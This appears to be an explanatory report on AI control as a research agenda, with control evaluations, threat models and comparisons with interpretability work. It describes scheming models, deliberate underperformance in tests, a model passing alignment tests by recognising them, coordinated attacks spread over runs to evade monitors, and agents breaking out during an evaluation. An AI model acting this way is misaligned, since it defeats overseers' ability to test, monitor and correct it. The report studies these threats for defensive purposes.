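# AI control as a research agenda built to be judged

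## What AI control is, and the complaint that safety agendas are too vague

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to use powerful AI systems safely even if they are misaligned and try to defeat the safeguards around them. A misaligned system is one whose goals differ from what its developers or users intend. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, proposed control as a research agenda in 2023 and 2024. Most earlier technical work on the dangers of advanced AI was called alignment and tried to give AI systems the right goals, which control does not attempt. Control's proponents say it also has a practical advantage, because companies and outsiders should find it easier to agree on what counts as evidence that a control measure works.

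That would be valuable because agreement of this kind is scarce in AI safety. The *Research Agendas* reference page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of the field's work first appears, says that agendas lay out areas of research that people are pursuing or think others should pursue, and that they make research more legible. One commenter on the forum thought that many so-called agendas did neither.

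### Agendas and framings

The commenter was giving opinions on several proposals that were new at the time. One was shard theory, which holds that human values are bundles of context-dependent habits of thought that a crude, genetically fixed reward system builds up over a person's life. The commenter expected many machine-learning researchers to agree already, but could not see what testable predictions followed from the theory. Another proposal, relaxed adversarial training, addresses the worry that a deceptive model may misbehave only when it is sure nobody is testing it. Researchers would search over what the model believes it has seen, instead of searching for an actual input that makes it misbehave. The commenter had a more basic objection to this proposal, which was that nobody yet knew how, or whether, one can ascribe beliefs to a model.

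The commenter concluded from these cases that many "agendas" lacked crucial details and would be better called "framings". The commenter added that machine-learning researchers do not publish framings without concrete results to support them, and that they see anyone who writes one up and then expects citations as claiming credit for ideas others may already have explored.

The other person in the exchange conceded that "agenda" was perhaps the wrong word and that the field did need experiments. But they argued that people sometimes need the correct framing before they can come up with interesting results at all. Their example was the distinction between outer alignment (whether the training objective captures what the developers want) and inner alignment (whether the trained model actually pursues that objective), which was first presented without concrete examples.

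Control itself supports this example. The 2019 work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that drew this distinction also described deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, Redwood Research's essay setting out the control agenda for a general audience, treats deceptive alignment as nearly the same thing as the threat control exists to meet, so the agenda took its central threat from a framing. But the reply answers only part of the complaint, because a funder or new researcher choosing among a dozen framings today cannot tell which ones will prove useful later.

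The complaint still has force. In March 2023 the machine-learning academic David Krueger published "Publish or Perish", a note on why safety researchers should try to make their work legible to existing academic communities. At the end of 2025, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* still listed OpenAI's public alignment agenda as "None", adding that one researcher there offers personal views. The survey also covers the approach that takes up most of the large companies' safety work, adjusting current models bit by bit in response to their outputs. The reasoning it gives for this approach includes eight assumptions in a row, among them that models will find it hard to deceive anyone at the first attempt, and the last begins with "maybe". The survey spent only about two hours on each entry and, by its own account, mostly captures research on which one can already write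 a paper, so it probably leaves out the vaguest proposals.

### Control and alignment

In its first publication on control, a paper from the end of 2023, Redwood tried the approach in a simple programming setting. The essay followed in early 2024. Its central demand is that AI companies make sure their safety measures prevent unacceptably bad outcomes even if the models are misaligned and deliberately try to subvert those measures. Filan (2024), in *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, a podcast interview with the agenda's two main proponents, described the aim more bluntly as making sure the AI systems could not take over the world even if they were trying to. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the approach is to assume the systems are egregiously misaligned and then look for techniques that let people use them anyway. A company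 that switched its models off would be safe from them, but control researchers want the work that the models can do.

The threat is scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training and tests in order to gain power later. Redwood Research describes two lines of defence against it, alignment, which here means making sure that models aren't scheming, and control, which means making sure that models couldn't get past the safety measures even if they were. A scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if both defences fail, and Redwood argues that control deserves at least roughly as much investment as alignment.

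Whether any model will ever scheme is disputed. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* calls the argument for deceptive alignment only moderately plausible and gives it 25%, with a question mark. It gives 80%, also with a question mark, to the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology. The evidence from existing systems is suggestive at best. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists attempts at self-preservation and blackmail in controlled experiments, under specific circumstances, as possible early warnings. But according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), a report by the safety organisation FAR.AI on a conference of control researchers, most of today's misbehaviour does not come from scheming. Control researchers do not need to settle the matter, because they study whether the safeguards would hold if a given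 model were scheming.

Researchers can get further with that question than with whether a model is scheming. An aligned model would behave perfectly through months of testing, but so would a scheming model that had worked out what the tests were for. Redwood Research concluded in 2024 that no known technique could tell the two apart with confidence, unless the model was too weak to scheme. To judge control, researchers only need to know what the model can do. *ControlConf 2026* describes this as turning safety into a capabilities question, which is easier to answer by experiment.

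The experiment is a control evaluation. A blue team designs and defends the safeguards, while a red team plays the part of the scheming AI. The red team searches for strategies by which the model could cause an outcome that everyone has agreed to count as a failure, and it trains the model to carry them out. The developer then estimates how probable the failure would be if the model used the best attacks the red team found.

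Control evaluations extend an older kind of test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could replicate and adapt on their own. Such tests can show that a model is too weak to do serious harm, but not what a developer should do once a model is no longer too weak. Redwood Research treats them as a special case of control evaluation in which the developer has no safeguards. When there are safeguards, a control evaluation also tests for one particular dangerous capability, the ability to beat them.

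Deception is still a problem, because a scheming model might hide its abilities from the red team too. Redwood says it does not expect to resolve this difficulty fully. It claims only that evaluating control is about as tractable as evaluating a company's security against human attackers, which is hard work for competent people with the company's backing but not conceptually mysterious.

Within the field, "control" means both a method of assessing risk and the class of techniques that might pass the assessment, as *ControlConf 2026* points out, so a person who "works on control" may be building safeguards or building tests for them. Outside the field, the word often has a wider sense. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses it for any tools that keep a finished system behaving as desired, often through monitoring and intervention, without assuming that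 the system is an adversary. This report uses Redwood's narrower sense.

### The dishonest bank clerk

AI control resembles the way a bank protects itself against theft by its own staff. No bank can be certain that all its employees are honest, and one that relied on careful hiring alone would eventually lose money. So it designs its checks on the assumption that an employee may be a thief. A large transfer needs a second signature, and the clerk who handles the cash does not also keep the books. Careful hiring, which corresponds to alignment, still makes sense, but the bank's safety does not depend on it. Redwood Research makes a similar comparison to companies that are serious about computer security, which find it easier to withstand a few compromised employees than to guarantee that they have none.

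Security specialists call this insider risk. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from personnel security, describes an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access in ways that could cause harm. It notes that the definition works for AI if one replaces "person" with "entity". Shlegeris (2025), in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, asked his audience to treat AIs as potential insider threats.

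Calling AIs "insiders" implies that companies will give them broad access. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Shlegeris contrasts a social network's users with its engineers. Software can fully restrict what users are able to do, whatever they type. Engineers need broad access to do their jobs, so the company relies on colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands. Shlegeris expects AIs that work inside AI companies to need an engineer's access, and says that the companies' security staff often picture them as users instead. He is not sure that he is right. One commenter thought that a company could probably get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. If so, companies could handle much of the problem with the kind of restrictions they already place on users.

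The comparison fails because scheming may not be rare among copies of a model. Thieves are rare among bank clerks, so a second signature usually comes from an honest person. Redwood Research likewise thinks it very unlikely that even a tenth of an AI company's employees are spies. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the others may well be too, and then another copy's approval is worth very little. There may also be a great many copies; in his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shlegeris imagined perhaps 100,000 working in parallel, each about 15 times as fast as a human.

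Banks also know roughly what a clerk is capable of, whereas a model could have abilities its developer hasn't detected. A clerk who steals risks dismissal and prison, but commenters on *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* doubted that current AI agents have anything comparable to lose. One of them added that a firm can sack one bad developer out of a hundred and keep the other 99, while any remedy for one misbehaving copy of a model has to apply to all hundred copies.

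Some of the differences help the defender, though. Employees can make plans and meet accomplices unobserved after work. By contrast, a developer can decide what information reaches a model, erase its memory and put it through the same situation again. Catching one copy in the act also reveals a great deal about all the others, while arresting a spy may leave the rest of the ring in place. Redwood Research concludes that defences against spies will not be enough against schemers, but that companies can extend many of them to AI.

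Like the bank's checks, control is aimed at one kind of problem. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of the agenda, argued in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that it addresses only deliberate scheming, and only in early transformatively useful AI. These are the first systems able to greatly speed up research or the economy while still far from superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every domain. Shlegeris called this a reasonable account of the main limitations, though he thought that control would catch some failures besides scheming and would still reduce risk from moderately superintelligent models. He replied that control "isn't a complete game plan" and is not presented as one.

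Wentworth could make such a specific criticism because Redwood had written down what control is for and what its limits are. The LessWrong commenter who challenged shard theory could only ask what it predicted. If control is clearer than other safety agendas, what does that clarity achieve, and what does it miss?

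## What makes a research agenda possible to judge

Whether control is clearer than its rivals depends on what one expects of an agenda. In most sciences this question rarely comes up, because researchers test rival theories by experiment and gradually drop those whose predictions keep failing. Safety researchers often can't do this, because their agendas concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, and they disagree about how much today's models reveal about those systems. Some regard success on a current model as good evidence, while others think it almost worthless. So until a decisive result comes in, they have to judge an agenda partly by how its proponents have set it up.

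### Five conditions

The field has no agreed checklist for whether a research agenda can be judged, so the five conditions below are this report's own. If an agenda meets them, an outsider should be able to tell whether a method has failed without trusting the people who proposed it.

1. The proponents state the problem and, if anyone or anything may work against a solution, name that adversary.
2. They fix in advance what will count as success.
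3. They have a test that can return failure.
4. Rival methods can take the same test, so that researchers can compare the results.
5. The proponents state the scope of the agenda, including what it leaves out.

The ratings for burglary-resistant safes meet all five. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, grades a safe TL-15 if its testers, using common hand and power tools, cannot get in through the door or front face within 15 minutes of working time. Opening the door or cutting a hole of six square inches counts as getting in. The adversary is a burglar with those tools, and a safe that gives way after 14 minutes fails. A buyer can compare a TL-15 safe with a TL-30 safe, which has held out for twice as long, and can find out what the grade doesn't cover, such as attacks on the back wall or with cutting torches.

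Without these conditions, a bad result is easy to escape. If the manufacturer could choose the number of minutes after seeing the attack, every safe would pass. And if nobody had specified the burglar's tools, the manufacturer could dismiss any successful break-in as unfair.

### Three verdicts

A TL-15 label shows only that a safe passed a break-in test. Real burglars may be more skilled than the testers or carry better tools. The owner may also be more likely to lose money to fraud than to burglary, in which case even an unbreakable safe would not help much. An AI safety agenda must likewise be judged on whether a method passes the agenda's test, whether the test predicts what would happen in real use, and whether success would matter.

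Medicine has an example of a treatment that passed its test but failed in use. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. But in 1989 the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large randomised trial run by American researchers, found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as patients on a placebo.

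Something similar happened in AI safety when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, describes the case in its December 2025 essay *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model was much better than its predecessors at recognising a test, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

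Experiments within an agenda can't establish that its success would matter, because that depends on where the danger comes from. Wentworth's criticism of control is mostly about whether success would matter. He could accept that a safeguard had passed its control evaluation and would work in practice, and still think the greatest dangers lay elsewhere.

The five conditions mainly help show whether a method has passed its test. An agenda can meet all five and still use a misleading test or address a minor problem.

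### Other virtues an agenda can have

Being well specified is different from being falsifiable. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a statement is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. "All swans are white" meets this criterion because a single black swan would refute it. But an agenda is mostly a plan, and a plan such as "keep AI systems safe even if they are scheming" is neither true nor false, just like "build a bridge here". Popper's criterion applies to the claims people make while carrying out the plan, for instance that certain safeguards would stop a certain model. A claim can also be falsifiable without being part of an agenda. A single scheming model would refute "no language model will ever scheme", but that claim isn't a plan for research.

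Popper also noticed that some meaningful claims can't be refuted. If someone claims that a white raven exists, no number of black ravens will prove them wrong. The claim that some version of a technique will eventually work has the same form.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought Popper was judging units that were too small. When a prediction fails, scientists rarely abandon a good theory and usually adjust the assumptions around it. Lakatos proposed to judge a whole research programme over time. He called it progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that come true, and degenerating if they only explain away failures. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed, they supposed another planet, Vulcan, and spent decades looking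 for it without finding it. The search was well specified, since astronomers knew roughly where Vulcan had to be and what finding it would involve, but it wasn't progressive. Lakatos also accepted that a degenerating programme may recover, so his criterion works best in hindsight, after funders have had to decide.

A well-specified problem can still be intractable. Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637, and mathematicians knew exactly what a proof would have to show, but nobody found one until 1994. People can also make progress on a poorly specified problem, as companies do when they make their chatbots more pleasant to talk to without having settled what would count as finished.

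Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it and see that it is unsolved. "Chatbots should not mislead their users" is legible because any minister would understand it, but there is no agreed line between misleading people and being tactful with them. Conversely, some of the best-specified problems in AI safety take even a trained person an afternoon to understand.

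A goal's importance is also separate from whether progress toward it can be judged. Building a computer that could beat the world chess champion was about as well specified as a goal can be, and IBM achieved it in 1997, but it had little effect on most people's lives. The question of what values a superintelligence should have may be among the most important there are, but nobody knows how to test an answer.

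### Two proposals without a usable test

Shard theory does poorly on the five conditions. Its proponents stated the problem of how a crude reward system gives rise to human values. But the LessWrong commenter who asked what the theory predicted had found its main gap. Without a prediction, the theory has no criterion for success and no test it could fail.

Still, the people behind the theory did useful work. In 2023 Alexander Turner, one of its main proponents, and his colleagues studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. They found they could redirect it by changing its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a decision. They soon did the same with a language model. Researchers call this steering, and Anthropic's experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a version of it. By the end of 2024 shard theory survived mainly through research that had grown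 out of it. As of 2026 steering has its own benchmarks, but shard theory still lacks an agreed test. Lakatos might have called the programme progressive, at least for a time, although it was never well specified.

Relaxed adversarial training began in a better position. Its proponents had a definite adversary, the deceptive model, and a clear test of success, which was whether they could establish that nothing the model might come to believe would make it misbehave. But the test required a search through the model's beliefs, and even the proposal's defender in the LessWrong exchange agreed that this was not feasible at the time.

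Researchers have since replaced the missing step with one they can perform. In latent adversarial training, they look for disturbances to a model's activations that make it misbehave, and train the model to withstand them. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering by Wu and colleagues, includes this among the methods that make models more robust against adversarial attack. Researchers can measure this kind of robustness and use it to compare methods. But a model that withstands every disturbance they tried might still misbehave if it came to believe something they had not thought of. As of 2026, the idea is still in use in this reduced form, but nobody has shown how to do the original search through beliefs.

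### A sharp test without an experiment

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Paul Christiano had founded that year, published a report called *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the cameras. The AI could know that the diamond was gone while its human overseers saw nothing wrong. ARC wanted a way to train the AI to answer questions according to what it knows.

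Overseers can reward only the answers that look right to them. An AI that works out what they would believe, and says that, will therefore score as well in training as one that reports what it knows. The two AIs give different answers only when the overseers are wrong, which is when the overseers most need an honest answer.

ARC judged proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker, which doesn't require running any code. The builder proposes a way of training the AI. The breaker describes a situation, which need only be possible, in which that training would produce the AI that imitates human beliefs. If the description is coherent, the proposal fails and the builder must revise it. In early 2022 ARC opened the game to outsiders and received 197 proposals. It gave prizes to 32 of them but regarded none as a solution.

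An agenda can therefore have a severe test without any experiments. ARC's problem was precisely defined, and proposals constantly failed its test. Comparing proposals was harder, because one counterexample rules out a proposal, and two rejected proposals may look equally bad even if one would nearly always work.

It is also doubtful whether the test tracks real use, since the breaker may defeat a good method with a situation that would never arise. In control, by contrast, the red team has to produce an attack that works on an actual model. ARC made its test so severe because it wanted methods that would still work on systems far beyond any it could experiment with. It later turned to formalising heuristic arguments, which are less strict than mathematical proofs and might explain why a network behaves as it does. The original worst-case problem is still open in 2026.

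### A number to optimise

Researchers had plenty of experiments on sparse autoencoders and a precise score, but still could not agree on whether the method was any good. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of activations, which are hard to interpret individually because each responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of "features" and rewrites each list as a combination of a few of them. Researchers hoped that every feature would correspond to a concept, such as baseball or legal terminology.

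In symbols, the autoencoder approximates a list of activations x by

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant, each d is a feature in the dictionary, and most of the weights z are zero. Researchers commonly train it to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty for using many features, and λ determines how heavily the penalty counts.

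This gave the field a number to optimise. Researchers could compare the errors of two designs that used the same number of features at a time. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on such work. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, its members call this a significant tactical error and say they would have progressed faster by measuring themselves on practical tasks. Zero error would have been valuable, but nobody expected to reach it, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error made possible. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a note on a related project, also warns that the error may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

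In early 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the DeepMind team, tried a task that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways that had not come up in training. They compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, a classifier that needs little compute and learns directly from labelled examples of the model's activations. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar requests. A classifier using about 20 of the autoencoder's features handled the familiar data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests, where the team had hoped its simplicity would help. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

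The DeepMind team had one positive result, as the features quickly exposed flaws in its own datasets. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) got similar results with simple methods, even at spotting poor data, though they did not rule out that autoencoders might be useful for other tasks. The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority but did not say that autoencoders were useless.

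Neel Nanda, who runs the team, explained why in a conference conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025). "It's really hard to conclude that a technique is useless," he said, because somebody might find the tweak tomorrow that makes all the problems go away, though he thought this unlikely. Smith and colleagues likewise wrote that fundamental flaws are extremely hard to tell from fixable ones. A long list of failed sparse autoencoders does not refute the belief that some other one would decipher a model. Researchers can refute a claim about a particular autoencoder on a particular task, but until 2025 they had made few such claims.

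The dispute has continued. *AxBench* mainly found that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders at steering a model's output towards a chosen topic. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied that the benchmark had underrated autoencoders. They used tagged posts from internet forums to choose and label the features, and steered almost as well as LoRA, a method of further training that needs little compute. Simply asking the model to mention the topic still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen's method also needs labelled data, whereas much of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they could find concepts without any.

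Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) examined the measurements themselves in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They built artificial activations out of 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew the right answer. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%. The researchers then used real language models to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed important parts at, or close to, random values. On a standard score for how interpretable the features were, the partly random versions got 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. On a test of making precise edits to a model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored slightly higher, with 0.73 against 0.72.

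Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six quality measures from the most widely used benchmark suite. At some settings, two of them gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained, which would make an untrained autoencoder the best. He also trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each, to test whether the benchmarks could tell the variants apart. Only seven of 34 scores showed a difference that was clearly more than chance, and four of those seven were basic measures of reconstruction. So researchers can measure something reliably and still not learn what they wanted to know, as happened to the DeepMind team with a reconstruction measure that was among the most dependable available.

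In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (October 2026), Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues reviewed 138 studies and found that researchers had been making four different claims: that an autoencoder recovers the true structure of the activations, that people can describe its features in a way that predicts when they occur, that the features reveal the computation the model actually performs, and that the features help with some task. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the others.

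The survey recommends starting with a linear probe when researchers already know what to look for, and first trying to alter a model's activations directly when they want to steer it. In one benchmark on controlling the language a model writes in, the direct method scored 84.5 and the autoencoder scored 42.3, though the two methods also altered different layers of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues see a better case for autoencoders when researchers want to explore a model without knowing what they will find.

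Researchers thus had a score for ranking sparse autoencoder designs, but no result on that score would have counted against the whole approach. The DeepMind team now asks whether success on a proxy task would make the researchers believe they had come closer to their goal. If not, they should find another task. This is good advice, though it is easier to follow when the goal is reasonably definite.

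### Does every agenda need a test?

Some researchers think that asking for tests in advance does harm. One commenter on the DeepMind essay argued that it is nearly impossible to say beforehand how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked the reader to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The same person later suggested that early AI researchers wanted to understand thinking, and that the field put this aside when deep learning offered clearer numbers to improve. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps, and that many people in AI safety expect such steps to reduce the risk substantially.

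The critic has some support from shard theory, which had no clear test but led to steering, and from sparse autoencoders, whose value remained in dispute after years of careful measurement. But nobody needed to rely on Newton's or Darwin's theories before the evidence was in, while an AI company that gives a possibly misaligned model broad access to its systems is already relying on its safeguards. It seems reasonable to let exploratory research go without a test for a while, but to demand one from any agenda that offers a company reasons to deploy a model.

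### How control scores

Control's proponents make that kind of offer. Nanda, who doesn't work on control, described whether a scheming model could escape and kill everyone as "a pragmatic, grounded question". The agenda does well on the five conditions, as you would expect given how much its proponents took from computer security. The scores below cover only whether outsiders can tell if a safeguard has passed, not whether control evaluations reflect real use or whether success would matter.

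| Condition | Control | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stated problem and adversary | Met | The problem is to prevent unacceptable outcomes, and the adversary is a scheming model, which the red team plays. |
| Success criterion fixed in advance | Partly met | The two teams agree beforehand which outcomes count as failure, but developers have no common limit for how probable those outcomes may be. |
| Test that can return failure | Met | A safeguard fails if the red team's attacks are too likely to succeed. A weak red team, or a model that hides its abilities, could still lead to a false pass. |
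| Comparison of rival methods | Partly met | Researchers can compare the safety and usefulness of rival safeguards in one setting. Results from different settings and red teams are hard to compare. |
| Stated scope | Met | The proponents aim mainly at scheming by early transformatively useful AI, and say openly that control is not a complete plan. |

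## The threat model and the test of attackers against defenders

The adversary in a control evaluation is a scheming model, but "scheming" describes only the model's goals. The red team also has to know how clever, well informed and well organised the model is assumed to be, because these assumptions largely determine how hard the test is. The threat model consists of these assumptions and the list of outcomes that count as failure.

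### How strong the adversary is

Control researchers usually make worst-case assumptions about the AI they are defending against. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* describes an adversary that is always trying to defeat the safeguards and whose copies all follow one coordinated strategy. It knows which safeguards the company uses and what kinds of task to expect. It can work out its strategy without writing down any reasoning that people could read. It can also randomize its actions at precise rates, for example by attacking on one task in 10,000.

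Researchers measure how well the model carries out its attacks rather than assuming it is good at them. In Redwood's first experiments, the model had to write programs with a hidden flaw, and sometimes it wrote one that got past every safeguard. The researchers used the share of attacks that got through as a cautious estimate of the risk. If they had assumed that a schemer always produces its best attack, they would have had to put safety at zero.

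The rules for the red team follow from this split between planning and execution. The team may study the kinds of task the model will face, practise against the monitor and calculate how often the model should attack. But it is not allowed to see the tasks in the final test, so the model has to adapt the team's plan to each task by itself.

Redwood Research assumes such a strong attacker for two main reasons. First, the assumptions may turn out to be true while control is still useful. A very clever person who knows some game theory can often find a near-optimal strategy in less than an hour, so a capable model might too. Second, the abilities are hard to test. To find out whether a model can attack on exactly one task in 10,000, researchers would have to train it to do so. The training would probably succeed but reveal little about the original model. If developers could argue that their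 models lacked such abilities, they might also run several weak experiments and rely on the one that happened to come out well.

Cryptographers have long reasoned the same way. In the 19th century Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The comparison is imperfect because a company may have far more control over what information reaches its models than the United States had over what reached the Kremlin.

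Being this generous to the attacker can lead to odd results. In one study, researchers needed a numerical method running on graphics processors to find the attacker's best strategy, and Redwood calls it "basically absurd" to think that an AI could do the same in its head. Safeguards that can withstand such an attacker may also be more burdensome than the real model warrants. *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore recommends fitting the safeguards to the model's actual limitations. The institute places models on a scale from those unable to scheme competently to those vastly better at it than any human, and thinks near-term models are unlikely to find the best response to a set of safeguards.

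This would save money, but the developer would then have to show that the model has those limitations, which is the kind of argument Redwood wanted to avoid. Redwood has still moved some way towards the cheaper approach, and now thinks that only about half of control research should make the worst-case assumptions.

### The case for testing abilities instead of motives

Control's proponents claim that a company can judge its safeguards without knowing what its models want. Their argument has three premises:

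1. If a system cannot cause an outcome even when it tries, its motives do not matter for that outcome.
2. Researchers can measure what a system is able to do more reliably than what it wants.
3. The red team attacks at least as well as the system would.

If all three are true and the red team fails, a scheming model would fail too.

*Near and medium term AI control safety cases* argues that a deliberate catastrophe requires an actor that is both able to cause it and disposed to do so. Removing either is enough to prevent the catastrophe, so a system's motives don't matter if it lacks the ability. Control works on ability, by raising the level that a catastrophe would require.

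But the test's conclusion covers only the outcomes on the list. A typical list might include a model copying itself out of the company's servers or breaking into the company's data centre. If nobody listed a model quietly spoiling a research project, the company learns nothing about that risk from a pass. A model can also cause harm without attacking the safeguards, for example by unknowingly producing poor safety research, and the safeguards may not stop it.

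In practice, "cannot" means "is unlikely to". Redwood Research says a set of safeguards has the control property if the model can't find and carry out a strategy with more than a small probability of an unacceptable outcome. As long as that probability is above zero, the model's motives still affect the total risk. In Redwood's example, if there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is 1%. Two companies with identical test results could therefore face very different risks if one has done better at alignment.

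### Measuring an ability the model may hide

Abilities are easier to measure than motives because a system can demonstrate an ability by using it. A weightlifter who raises 150 kilograms has shown that he can, whatever he was thinking, but no comparable feat would prove that he is honest.

Safeguards pass a control evaluation when the model attacking them fails, but the model may fail because it isn't trying. A scheming model that wanted a company to rely on weak safeguards would only have to attack them badly on purpose.

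Redwood's remedy is to train the model to attack. Researchers choose tasks on which they can recognise success, show the model good examples and reward it when it succeeds, so that the training works against any tendency to hold back. They can also estimate the model's ability indirectly by testing it on a harmless task of similar difficulty, extrapolating from smaller models or looking for an easier task that sets an upper limit. Training can also lead researchers to overestimate the model's original ability, because it may teach the model something it could not do before. To guard against this, they need a wide range of tasks and must keep training tasks separate from test tasks.

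Control evaluations are harder for a model to fool than alignment tests. A model can pass an alignment test by recognising it and behaving well, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have done in the Anthropic tests that found no misbehaviour. To fool a control evaluation, it would have to keep attacking badly while researchers trained it to attack well. Redwood expects such training to work on early transformatively useful AI, even if the model resists it, but says there are "some serious concerns".

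The safeguards also reintroduce the question of motives. Many of them rely on a weaker model to watch the stronger one, so the company has to decide which models are weak enough to trust. Redwood Research admits that the test for trustworthiness is "very methodologically messy" and doubts that the idea of a trusted model will still be usable when control becomes important. If the monitor is also a schemer, a red team that assumed it was honest will have tested the wrong setup.

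### Whether the red team attacks well enough

The premise about the red team is the hardest to defend, because nobody can compare human attackers with a schemer that does not yet exist. Redwood Research argues that the humans have three advantages. They have plenty of time to think and can get help from colleagues and AI assistants, whereas the model may have to plan without writing anything down. They also know more about the safeguards. And when an attack fails, they can try another, while a schemer that gets caught may never have another chance.

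The generous assumptions described above are meant to preserve those advantages. The red team gives the model a ready-made plan, so the model doesn't have to be a good strategist to do well in the test. The test would be misleading only if the model found a better plan than the red team's.

A model might outdo the red team without being cleverer, simply by being different. Its copies could agree on signals that humans overlook. Redwood is very unsure how well models as clever as top human experts could do this, and does not know how to measure the skill without training that might greatly improve it. Humans could also lose their advantage in thinking time. If AI research speeds up, companies may change their software and working methods every few months, and thousands of fast copies could soon have spent longer thinking about the latest setup than any person has.

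*ControlConf 2026* reports that Asa Cooper Stickland of UK AISI showed at the ControlConf meeting in April 2026 that attacks spread over several runs can beat strong monitors that examine one run at a time. A red team that kept each attack within a single run, as in an earlier kind of test, would have overrated those monitors. Control's proponents do not expect the premise about the red team to hold for systems far beyond human ability.

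Proponents answer part of this objection well by pointing out that companies can rerun the tests when it matters. Redwood defines control evaluations as tests of the actual model under the actual safeguards. An experiment in 2026 does not have to predict how a 2028 model will behave, because the company can have a red team test the 2028 model before giving it important work. Redwood also suggests repeating the evaluation during training, for instance whenever effective training compute has grown fourfold. (Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional hardware.) On this view, much of today's research prepares companies for these later tests by giving them experienced red teams and working tools.

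Rerunning the tests accounts for changes in the model, the software and the tasks, but it helps much less against strategies that the new red team also fails to imagine. It also requires skilled attackers with access and enough time, just when the company is most eager to deploy. Outside testers have begun to do such work inside companies, though.

The test itself can be dangerous. Redwood Research anticipated this objection, arguing that an evaluation can be much safer than ordinary use, partly because harmless tasks can often stand in for dangerous ones. But in July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's servers during an evaluation of their hacking skills. This was not a control evaluation, but it is a reason to doubt that a model will stay inside a test just because its developers intended it to.

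### What a pass is worth

Suppose that the red team has done its work and the safeguards have held. For any attack a, let s(a) be the share of attempts that the safeguards stop. Then

measured safety = the smallest s(a) among the attacks the red team tried

true safety = the smallest s(a) among all possible attacks

The red team tries only some of the possible attacks, so true safety can be lower than measured safety but never higher. If the safeguards stop three attacks 99%, 97% and 96% of the time, the researchers report 96%. They would still report 96% if the safeguards stopped a fourth attack, one the researchers hadn't thought of, only 60% of the time.

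A new attack can lower the measured score but cannot raise it. This gives companies a bad incentive, because the company with the least imaginative red team will tend to get the best score. A score of 96% means little unless readers know who attacked, for how long and with what help.

The safeguards may stop fewer than 96% of attacks even if the model uses only the three known ones. Those attacks succeed 1%, 3% and 4% of the time, but possibly on different tasks. A model that could tell which attack would work on which task would then succeed on up to 8% of tasks, and the safeguards would stop only 92% of attacks. To rule this out, the red team has to let the model choose an attack for each task.

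All this assumes that the researchers know each percentage exactly, whereas in reality they estimate it from a limited number of trials. Suppose they run 300 independent trials of an attack and the safeguards never fail. If the true failure rate were 1%, the probability of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

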